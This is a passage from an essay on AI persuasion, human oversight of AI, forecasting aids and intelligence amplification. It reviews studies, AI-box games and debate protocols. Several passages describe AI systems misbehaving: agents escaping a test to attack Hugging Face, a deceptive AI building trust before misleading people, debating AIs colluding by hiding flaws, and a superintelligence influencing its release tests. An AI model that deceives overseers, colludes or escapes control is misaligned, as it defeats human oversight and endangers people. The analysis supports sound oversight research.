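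Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and that seems right. In the 2002 games, two people who had expected to refuse gave in, but they stood to gain only $10 or $20 by refusing. The third win shows less, because Yudkowsky thought the people who offered him money were more curious than convinced that they could hold out. A real AI may also get out without persuading anyone, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did when they escaped their test.

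### AI against champion debaters

There is now much better evidence on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

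The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
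| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved people's views by about 13 points. Of those who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p, and AI increased it by 21p.

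The researchers then tried training 43 returning debaters for eight hours with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI stayed four points ahead.

Slowing the AI down worked much better. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. So the AI's lead seems to come mostly from the amount of information it supplies, and less from insight into the person it is talking to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier research that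 also suggests facts make AI persuasive, and finds conflicting evidence on whether tailoring messages to a person's psychology helps.

People mostly didn't notice when a persuader's facts were wrong. The share of its claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones.

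A 13-point effect is far from the control over a human mind that Yudkowsky described, and most of it wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The effect on donations was also gone. But fading helps only if a decision can wait or be reversed, so it wouldn't help if a gatekeeper gave in even once.

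### Who resists, and what helps them

If better reasoning protects people, good reasoners should be harder to talk out of a right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI. The researchers had told the adviser which answer to argue for.

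People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted more. Someone one standard deviation above average on this trait was about 4 percentage points less likely to give in. Knowing the answer helped more. The AI persuaded an estimated 82% of people who had the right answer but were only 50% confident in it, compared with 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people with the wrong answer, confidence made little difference. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

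The largest differences came from telling people whether the AI adviser had been right. In one experiment, the AI argued on the last question against a correct answer that the participant had been especially sure of. When it had been wrong on all four earlier questions, it persuaded 21% of participants who had been told so after each one and 48% of those who hadn't. People couldn't tell from the conversations alone that they had a bad adviser.

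A good record can also make it easier for an AI to mislead people. In another experiment, people learned the correct answer after every question. An AI that had been right four times out of four persuaded 90% of people on the fifth question, although the answer it argued for was wrong half the time. An AI that had been right only twice persuaded 55%. A deceptive AI would therefore benefit from giving honest advice until the decision that mattered, which is how MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to behave.

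General knowledge about AI may not be enough to protect people from its persuasion. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that people who knew more about AI trusted its competence less, but it found no sign that they were harder to persuade. A well-timed warning looks more promising. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some people just before a political conversation that an AI can be prompted to manipulate and may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's opinions by 48%. Telling them which side the AI would take added no detectable protection.

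This is a large effect for a few sentences of text. The paper has not yet gone through peer review. Participants also read the warning immediately before they needed it, so it may work less well on somebody who read it last year. It's also unclear whether the warning made people better judges of the arguments or just harder to persuade. The two are difficult to tell apart on disputed political questions, where both sides have decent arguments.

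Inoculation also gives people practice. The psychologist William McGuire developed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. People see a weakened version of a manipulative argument and learn what is wrong with it, which should make the full version easier to resist. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes using inoculation to teach people about AI by letting them experience its failures. It cites a review of many studies in which the protection extended to arguments the training hadn't covered, and a campaign that showed 90-second videos about manipulation to about 5.4 million YouTube users.

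Those videos covered techniques such as emotional language and false choices between two options. They might help against an AI that flatters people, and Jones and colleagues found that flattery in an AI's first message was associated with success. They would probably help less against 37 factual claims in 14 minutes, because a false claim often uses no manipulative technique, and recognising that it is false takes knowledge or time to look it up.

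### When people ought to be persuaded

AI can also argue people out of false beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, explained why they believed it, and then discussed it with an AI that tried to change their minds. In the first experiment, their average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 69.6 out of 100. In the second, with a newer model, it fell from 80.5 to 65.9, while people who talked to an AI about something unrelated became only 1.4 points less confident. About 23% of those who leaned towards believing their theory beforehand ended up leaning against it.

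Participants gave these ratings right after the conversation. In the original experiments, published by the same researchers in 2024, the effect was still there two months later. That is a long time for the effect of a single conversation to last, although Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that it could fade over a longer period.

The researchers also removed parts of the conversation one at a time to find out what made it work. Neither halving the length of the AI's answers nor presenting the exchange as a debate noticeably weakened the effect. A single message still lowered belief by almost 12 points, but when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In data from one of the 2024 experiments, people who scored higher on open-minded thinking also changed their minds more, which is the opposite of what one would expect if good reasoners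 were simply harder to persuade.

In the conversations about conspiracies, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference, unlike the warning in Orchinik and Rand's political experiments. One possible reason is that the political warning also said the AI might be one-sided. Another is that the evidence supported what the AI said about conspiracies. If so, that would be good news, because a useful warning should protect people more from bad arguments than from good ones. Researchers could test this by giving the same warning before true and false arguments.

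*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), also led by Costello, reports that the same skill can do harm. A rational person is moved by good arguments and not by bad ones, so it would be a mistake to measure her rationality by how little an AI can move her. Someone who never changes her mind is safe from manipulation, but will also keep every false belief she has.

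Unfortunately, an argument's persuasiveness may tell her little about which kind it is. In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, the AI won people over to a true answer 78% of the time and to a false one 63% of the time. Half of the answers it argued for were true, so the chance that a person it had just persuaded was now right was

0.78 ÷ (0.78 + 0.63) = 55%.

Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. Somebody whom a human had persuaded was therefore right about 66% of the time. The humans were less persuasive, but being persuaded by them was a better sign that the answer was true. (The sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference.)

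If an AI could argue equally well for anything, the figure would stay at 50%, as it was before the conversation. A listener who knew this should give no weight to how convincing the AI sounded. She should still consider evidence she could check herself, or find someone able to challenge the argument.

### Judging a debate between two AIs

A person facing a persuasive AI could get help from another AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) traces this idea to Irving and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The hope is that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one. Suppose one AI claims that a long program is safe to run, and its opponent replies that line 400 opens a connection to the internet. The judge may only need to read line 400, not understand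 the whole program.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues had people judge debates about a story that the AI debaters could read but the judges couldn't. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help. This early result was encouraging, but the judges only lacked information, while a supervisor of superintelligence would also be less capable than the AI.

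Later experiments used questions on which people may already hold mistaken opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after reading a debate between two AIs. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% with the debate but fell by 1.3% when a single AI advised them instead. The second AI therefore seems to matter, though the gain is modest. AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than the human judges (78.5% against 70.1%).

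*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a larger improvement, from 41.3% of answers correct before a debate to 57.6% after it. It also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a rise of that size could easily be chance. Even after the debates, the judges were wrong more than two times in five, which would be a poor record for people deciding whether to release a dangerous system.

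Debate also depends on the second AI trying to win. If both systems would benefit from an internet connection, neither has a reason to mention line 400.

Supervision also gets harder as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes research by Engels and colleagues, who measured how often a weaker AI could successfully oversee a stronger one in four kinds of game. Debate worked best for a given difference in skill, but every method failed more often as that difference grew.

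### Supervisors who trust the machine

Most supervisors will see one system's recommendation rather than a debate. The recommendation will usually be right, and they will have to notice when it's wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examined two ways of supervising this kind of AI and found that it was hard to give human judges useful help.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an example of automation bias in medicine. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other forty were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

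| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made hardly any difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made errors unusually common, so a real product would mislead radiologists less often. But people may check less carefully when errors are rare.

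Other medical studies found the same weakness. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* mentions a randomised trial in which doctors using a modern language model followed it even when it was wrong.

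Experts are less prone to automation bias in some settings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was weak or absent when specialists did tasks from their own jobs. It was more common among online workers, who were paid to finish quickly and had no stake in the result. It is fair to criticise many experiments for relying on such workers, and the criticism may apply to those on persuasion too. But the finding offers limited comfort about superintelligence, because nobody has years of experience checking a superintelligence's work.

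*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which showing people the AI's reasons increased their over-reliance on it, except when the reasons made the answer easy to check. Asking people to decide before they saw the AI's answer reduced over-reliance. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), software made people wait ten seconds before deciding whenever their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10, and their decisions improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also suggests helping people form accurate expectations of how well a system performs.

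Only the last of these closely resembles training. The others change the order or pace of the work, so they can help a supervisor who has never heard of automation bias.

European law puts more weight on awareness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, requires the companies that provide these systems to enable overseers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output. Overseers must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system.

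The power to stop a system is necessary, as OpenAI's decision to continue its test in June showed, but people also have to use it. Requiring overseers to be aware of bias is a weak rule, because a company could try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual and, as even CFAR accepts, knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. A stricter rule could require companies to slip known errors into the system's output and measure how many the overseers catch. This would also give overseers the feedback that helped people most in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

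### Whether training can keep up

What people know and do still makes a considerable difference against the AI of 2026. If Orchinik and Rand's warning, which is only a few sentences long, had worked equally well in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it would have cut AI's effect from about 13 points to 6.7, roughly what the professional canvassers achieved without a warning. The comparison is rough because the topics and countries were different, but it suggests that AI's current advantage over human experts is small enough for a simple precaution to matter.

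Being a careful thinker seems to help less. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, AI advisers succeeded 18 percentage points more often than human ones. In their earlier experiments, a one-standard-deviation difference in enjoyment of effortful thinking was associated with a difference of about 4 points. Among the radiologists, wrong advice lowered the accuracy of the most experienced group by 37 points, more than the 26-point gap between that group and the least experienced.

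AI's advantage will probably grow, because AI can improve faster than people can. Chess ratings give a rough illustration. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. Suppose a supervisor is that far behind an AI, and a very good course adds 100 points to her rating. Her expected score rises to 15%. If the next model is 200 points stronger, her expected score falls to 5%, which is lower than before the course.

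Training therefore seems unlikely to make people safe in an open argument with a superintelligence, but a supervisor can set limits on the argument. She can insist on short, slow answers, which were enough to remove AI's lead over the coached debaters. She can also decide beforehand that nothing the AI tells her will be enough to release it, and that she will need test results from people who have never spoken to it. With that rule, she could admit that she had no answer to the AI's argument and still refuse to release it.

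Good reasoning would help her choose the rule and understand why to keep to it even when an exception looks justified. A superintelligence might still get around the rule, for instance by influencing the tests or the people who run them. And if its makers want to use it for anything important, someone will eventually have to decide that the evidence is good enough to let it act.

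## AI reasoning aids and biological enhancement

Training people to reason better may not be enough to keep up with AI, so some people hope for larger gains from AI systems that help people judge and cooperate, or from raising human intelligence by biological or technical means. Such AI systems could reach many people within months, while raising human intelligence might take a generation.

### Building some tools early

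In a March 2025 proposal published by the research group Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that people who worry about AI should try to speed up some kinds of AI. They want tools that help people anticipate what is coming and cooperate, and tools against particular dangers, such as software that automates safety research or stops someone from making a new virus.

Advocates of speeding up AI reasoning tools accept that companies will build most valuable ones anyway, so nobody could bring one forward by decades. But a tool that earns little money might arrive months or years later than it could. People might speed one up by collecting examples of bad decisions and training an AI to spot them, designing a test for developers to compete on, persuading a company to give the work more computing power, or making a clumsy tool easy enough for busy officials to use. A small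 group can do most of this without anyone else's agreement, whereas slowing AI development usually requires rivals to agree.

A few months could matter if they change whether a dangerous ability or the tool that protects against it comes first. Suppose the tool is expected to arrive three months after the ability, and the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of twelve months. The tool then has a 40% chance of arriving first. Bringing it forward by six months raises that chance to 60%.

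This example assumes that the race is close. If the tool were likely to arrive five years late, getting it six months sooner would make almost no difference. The work might also speed up AI in general, and if the danger came six months sooner too, the chance would stay at 40%. Forethought thinks that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools now, which is a large share given that the number of months they would gain is a guess.

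### How three aids would work

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes trying a forecasting aid from a start-up called FutureSearch. The aid is a program that guides a language model through a long piece of research and runs copies of it to research separate parts of the question. Alexander asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes, the program had started three copies and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a 7% chance, partly because more than 200 viruses cause colds and many people wouldn't bother to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness.

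Some developers combine models from several companies and have them debate the forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Developers can also give an AI only the information available before a past event, see what it predicts, change its instructions and try again. Human forecasters can't practise this way because they can't forget outcomes they already know.

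A fact-checking aid could split a report into separate claims, look for evidence on each, and mark those that seem false. Suppose a persuasive AI makes 40 claims in a conversation, and four are false. A checker that catches three of the false claims and wrongly marks three true ones gives the listener six warnings, half of them mistaken. This is better than no warnings, but she still has to judge each one, and she gets no warning about the fourth false claim. Forethought also imagines a database that traces each new fact to the plans it affects. When OpenAI staff saw agents online in May, such a database might have linked that fact to every later decision that assumed the agents were offline.

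A negotiation aid could find agreements that the parties miss because they hide what they want. Suppose two governments are discussing a pause in AI development. One gives strict inspections 80 points and a long pause 20. The other gives a short pause 80 points and light inspections 20. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 50 points. If they agree on strict inspections and a short pause, each gets 80. Neither wants to reveal how little it cares about one of the issues, because it would then find it harder to demand something in return for conceding it. An aid that saw both sets of scores in confidence could suggest the trade.

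But governments could lie to the aid, and it couldn't make them keep the agreement. Forethought warns that better tools for cooperation could also help a small group take power, or help someone make credible extortion threats. If people used such tools to make binding commitments too early, humanity might be stuck with a bad choice.

### AI in forecasting contests

Forecasting is the easiest of these tasks to score. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better) in *How well can large language models predict the future?*.

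By July 2026, AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Some ForecastBench questions concern regular data, such as share prices, where it helps greatly that a machine can look up thousands of figures. Others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from similar forecasting sites. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these as well, which no AI had done before.

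The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, however, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. These are fair criticisms, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

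Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy the market. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants had reliably beaten the prices they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both came close, so the human forecasters had no clear advantage over the market either. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but it would not help a laboratory predict whether the agents in next week's test will reach the internet, because no market covers that question.

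Live contests have had similar results. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of work by the forecasting website Metaculus, covers four quarterly contests between professional forecasters and the best AI systems, ending in mid-2025. The professionals led in all four, although one lead was small enough to be due to chance. They were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

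On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the start-ups that enter the cup, compares such wins to exhibition results. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This does not prove that AI can beat the market, because it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history and people rarely hear about developers who lost their stakes.

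AI is probably now about as good as the best individual forecasters at questions that will be answered within a few months. It is also far cheaper and faster. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A safety team could therefore ask an AI for a forecast before every test, and again whenever something odd happened.

Hedge funds have so far been the fastest to buy AI forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The start-up Mantic has also worked for the British government, and it supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry. An AI company could easily buy the same service, but it would be harder to make sure that whoever is on call at night consults it and pays attention to the answer.

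### People forecasting with AI help

Good forecasts from an AI may not improve a person's judgement if she ignores them or follows them blindly. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 991 people, who each answered six forecasting questions. Some had an AI assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had one instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before. A control group had a weaker AI that gave no forecasts.

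People with either of the better assistants were 24–28% more accurate than the control group. For comparison, an hour of training improved the forecasts of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers by about 10%, though that gain lasted for a year and the studies measured different things. One question had some extreme answers that distorted the results. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

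It is odd that an assistant designed to give bad advice helped so much. It may have supplied useful facts along with its bad forecasts, or discussing a question may have made people think harder. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the trial can't show what caused the gain. If people mostly benefited from the facts, a search engine might have helped nearly as much.

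AI might also help people judge research. Identifying sound alignment proposals is hard, much like telling which published scientific findings are reliable. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes markets in which people and AI programs traded together on whether findings would replicate. The mixed markets' errors were generally smaller than or similar to those of the alternatives. Alignment proposals for superintelligence are harder to check because nobody can test them on a system that doesn't exist yet.

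### Forecasts about what to do

Someone deciding whether to support a pause in AI development wants to know what would happen if governments paused, which requires a conditional forecast. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did much worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there expect steady improvement but still think the best humans are ahead.

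Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is very dangerous. If it is, there is a 40% chance of catastrophe without a pause and a 20% chance with one. If it isn't, the figures are 2% and 1%. A pause therefore halves the risk either way. But governments are more likely to pause when they are frightened, so suppose they pause 80% of the time if AI is very dangerous and 10% of the time if it isn't. The chance of catastrophe if they pause is then

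(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01) ÷ 0.45 = 18%,

and if they don't, it is

(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.02) ÷ 0.55 = 9%.

An official who read only these two forecasts would think a pause doubled the risk. She needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen with and without a pause, all else being equal. No one can observe both outcomes in the real world, so the Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play again. This is a clever way to measure causal forecasting, but success in a game would be only modest evidence that someone can forecast the effects of treaties.

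AI systems, like people, tend to underestimate AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists as one failure an AI system's forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous unsolved problems in mathematics) that year. Predictions based on past rates of change work well in most fields but have been too low for AI. Asking a forecasting system to assume rapid AI progress doesn't solve the problem, because the system raises all its estimates about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply.

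So these aids are currently strongest on the questions that matter least for AI takeover. They could still help with smaller intermediate questions, such as whether a supplier will deliver chips on time or whether a bill will pass.

### What people lose by relying on AI

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that people who rely on AI exchange understanding for reliable answers. Someone who has worked through a proof knows why the theorem is true, while someone who has only heard the theorem from a trustworthy AI has a true belief and good reason to hold it, but couldn't defend it or notice a mistake in it. Hila thinks only the first person has full knowledge.

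If many people make this exchange, Hila expects them to stop checking evidence and to lose the incentive to learn. Whole professions would then know less, and errors would spread because fewer people could catch them. The spread of uncaught errors is the most serious of these problems for AI safety, because supervisors who no longer understand the work can't oversee the system that does it.

People already rely on doctors and engineers without understanding medicine or bridges, and are much better off for it. Hila accepts this kind of trust when people check that a source is reliable, but thinks they have a duty to understand their own field. That seems a reasonable distinction. Hila's 2024 claim that language models only pass on what people have already worked out is now out of date, because models have since begun to solve open problems in mathematics. This makes the loss of understanding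 more worrying, because an AI's answer may now be one that no human has checked.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people lose skill in this way. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems. In one experiment, some participants could ask an AI for the answers to the first twelve problems, until the researchers removed it without warning. On three further problems, these participants got 57% right, while people who had never had the AI got 74%. The first group also skipped more problems (20%, compared with 11%).

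That experiment was flawed because the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but a weak student with an AI could copy three answers and stay in. They ran a second experiment with a test beforehand, and 585 people remained after exclusions. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The table shows how results in the second experiment varied with the way people used the AI.

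| During practice | Final problems solved |
|---|---|
| Had no AI | 77% |
| Had AI and mostly asked for answers | 65% |
| Had AI and asked for hints or explanations | 76% |
| Had AI but didn't use it | 89% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who had no AI. But the people with AI chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested to begin with. Nobody earned more for solving problems, which made copying tempting. The experiment also lasted only about fifteen minutes, so it doesn't show whether the loss would grow or disappear over months.

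A similar effect appears in programming, which is closer to AI safety work. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a randomised study of 52 developers learning to use an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who learned with AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with about 67% for those who learned without it. Staff at AI laboratories who learn with AI help may find it harder to check AI-written code.

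A simple change to the software can reduce the damage, at least in a short experiment. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested 704 people, also on fractions. Between problems, some saw a message about how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. The message cut the odds that they would ask for a complete answer by about half. It also raised the odds of solving a problem in the final test by about 51%, which would turn an even chance into 60%. Awarding points for working without help made no detectable difference.

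Losing some skill to an AI aid may be worth it if the AI is usually right, but it can also make the AI's deliberate deception harder to catch. Suppose an analyst working alone is wrong 20% of the time. If she uses an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, and she catches 40% of its errors, she is wrong only 3% of the time. If years of relying on it halve the share of errors she catches, this rises to 4%, still far better than working alone. But if the AI deliberately misleads her once about something important, and she is as likely to catch this as any other error, its chance of succeeding has risen from 60% to 80%.

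A laboratory could keep most of the benefit of AI assistance by having some staff regularly work without it and measuring how well they do. It should be especially careful to do this with the people who decide whether to release a new model, since they most need to be able to disagree with an AI.

### The case for more intelligent people

Human intelligence amplification (HIA) would make people less dependent on AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on HIA, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that it would reduce the risk from AI. He begins with a "reversal test", which he admits isn't a proof. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would lower the risk, and today's level is very unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help.

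Some would dispute his first step, and whether it holds depends partly on how far ahead one looks. If people had all been a little less clever, they might not have been able to build advanced AI, and humanity would be safer this century. Over a much longer period it might be less safe, because it would be worse at dealing with plagues and asteroids.

Benson-Tilsen's best argument is that building a safe AI takes more understanding than building one that kills everyone. Developers can also learn to make AI powerful by trial and error, because failed attempts don't kill anybody. If safety has to work at the first serious attempt, people must get it right by thinking it through beforehand, so extra intelligence should help with safety more than with building AI.

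He also expects several indirect benefits. If millions of very able people were curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AI to do it. A richer society could spend more on monitoring AI developers. Developers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were clearly more intelligent than they were and knew as much about AI. These benefits depend on wide access to enhancement. If only a small group could become more intelligent, it might escape everyone else's control.

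### Brighter people could build AI sooner

Benson-Tilsen accepts that some of the new geniuses would work on AI, but argues that a society that steers its cleverest people towards something so dangerous has a deeper problem, which would also take intelligence to solve. That may be true, but the geniuses could finish building the AI before anyone solved that problem.

To see what the disagreement depends on, suppose a person needs an IQ of 130 to help build dangerous AI and 160 to help make it safe. These thresholds are invented, and IQ is only a rough measure of research ability. IQ scores roughly follow a normal distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

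| Per million people | Average IQ of 100 | Average IQ of 115 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 130 | 23,000 | 159,000 | 7 times |
| Above 160 | 32 | 1,350 | 43 times |

The number of people who could work on safety grows much faster, which supports Benson-Tilsen. If the two jobs needed the same ability, both groups would grow at the same rate, and the result would depend on which job people chose. At present, building AI generally pays more. Even in the table, about 136,000 more people could build AI, while only about 1,300 more could make it safe. If AI companies are already short of talent, the extra builders could create dangerous AI before the safety researchers finish.

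Benson-Tilsen thinks more intelligent company leaders might refuse to build dangerous AI because they would see the danger as vividly as people see the danger of jumping off a roof. Some might, but in the game with two laboratories, both leaders could judge the risk correctly and still race. A more intelligent leader might still race too, unless she also cared more about everyone else or had a reason to trust her rival.

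This is why some rationalists have argued for improving people's rationality before their intelligence. In their view, well-meaning and fairly clever people create the worst dangers, and people with better judgement would put any extra ability to safer uses. Opponents argue that hardly anyone enjoys studying probability, whereas many people would take a pill that made them cleverer and richer. Intelligence might also make rationality easier to learn.

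During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American leaders had agreed to attack if the Soviet Union shot down one of their spy planes over Cuba. When a plane was shot down, they realised the shootdown might have been a mistake and held back. Some people conclude that intelligence prevented a war. Others think the leaders' willingness to stop and consider the consequences mattered more. The second explanation seems better, because the same clever people had made the reckless plan.

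The order matters less than people in the dispute suggest, because people can try both. Rationality training is available now, even if its effects are modest, and the biological methods cannot yet produce geniuses.

### Whether either would arrive in time

Some methods of amplification would be genetic. Couples using IVF could choose among their embryos, or scientists might learn to edit an embryo's DNA safely. Choosing among embryos would have a limited effect. If the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos had a standard deviation of three points, the highest of ten would be, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of less than five points. Larger gains would probably require editing or a more advanced method, and these may take many years to develop.

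Whatever the method, the children would then have to grow up, and a child born in 2027 would not turn 25 until 2052. If a powerful method took another ten years to develop, the first children born using it would start their careers in about 2062. Drugs, gene therapy or brain implants for adults would avoid most of this wait, but nobody has yet used them to make a healthy adult much more intelligent. A large change to a person's brain could also change what they care about.

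Most people who expect AI to be dangerous expect it sooner than that. If AI progressed at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, it would become more valuable than a leading company's human programmers in mid-2027. The worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate study expected AI to become the main influence on the future in 2045. If so, amplified children would arrive too late. The sceptics expected this to happen in 2450, which would leave time for many generations of amplified children.

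AI reasoning aids are in a much better position than biological enhancement because forecasting systems already work, and an organisation could start using one this month. But governments and companies may need a few years to change how they make decisions, and the aids may become good enough to help with the hardest questions only shortly before AI becomes dangerous. Better aids also come from better AI, so faster AI progress doesn't necessarily leave more time to use them.

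The next table shows how much a slowdown could matter. It gives the chance that dangerous AI still hasn't arrived after 2, 25 and 35 years, assuming the same chance of arrival every year. Two years allows time for people to adopt AI aids, 25 for children born soon to grow up, and 35 for children born after another decade of research to grow up.

| Yearly chance that dangerous AI arrives | Not here after 2 years | After 25 years | After 35 years |
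|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 90% | 28% | 17% |
| 1% | 98% | 78% | 70% |

Cutting the yearly chance from 5% to 1% hardly changes the prospects of AI aids, which would probably arrive in time anyway. The same cut makes amplification nearly three times as likely to arrive in time if the children are born soon, and about four times as likely if they are born a decade later. Benson-Tilsen's case depends largely on such a cut. He notes that Yudkowsky regards amplification as perhaps the main way out of the danger, but only after people have somehow delayed AI.

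A halt to all AI research would stop AI reasoning aids from improving. If the halt covered only the most powerful systems, people could keep using existing forecasting tools, and governments would have time to learn to use them. But people would also have more years to lose skills by relying on AI, so habits such as working without it would matter more.

Even a long delay may not leave enough time for amplification. Under Kokotajlo's plan to put off superintelligence until 2040, a child born in 2027 would be only thirteen by then. MIRI's proposed ban, which might last for several generations, would leave enough time, but people of ordinary intelligence would have to enforce it for at least the first 25 years. After that, brighter people might solve alignment, or find ways to build superintelligence with so little computing power that inspectors could no longer detect it.

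## What the rationalist movement has achieved and damaged

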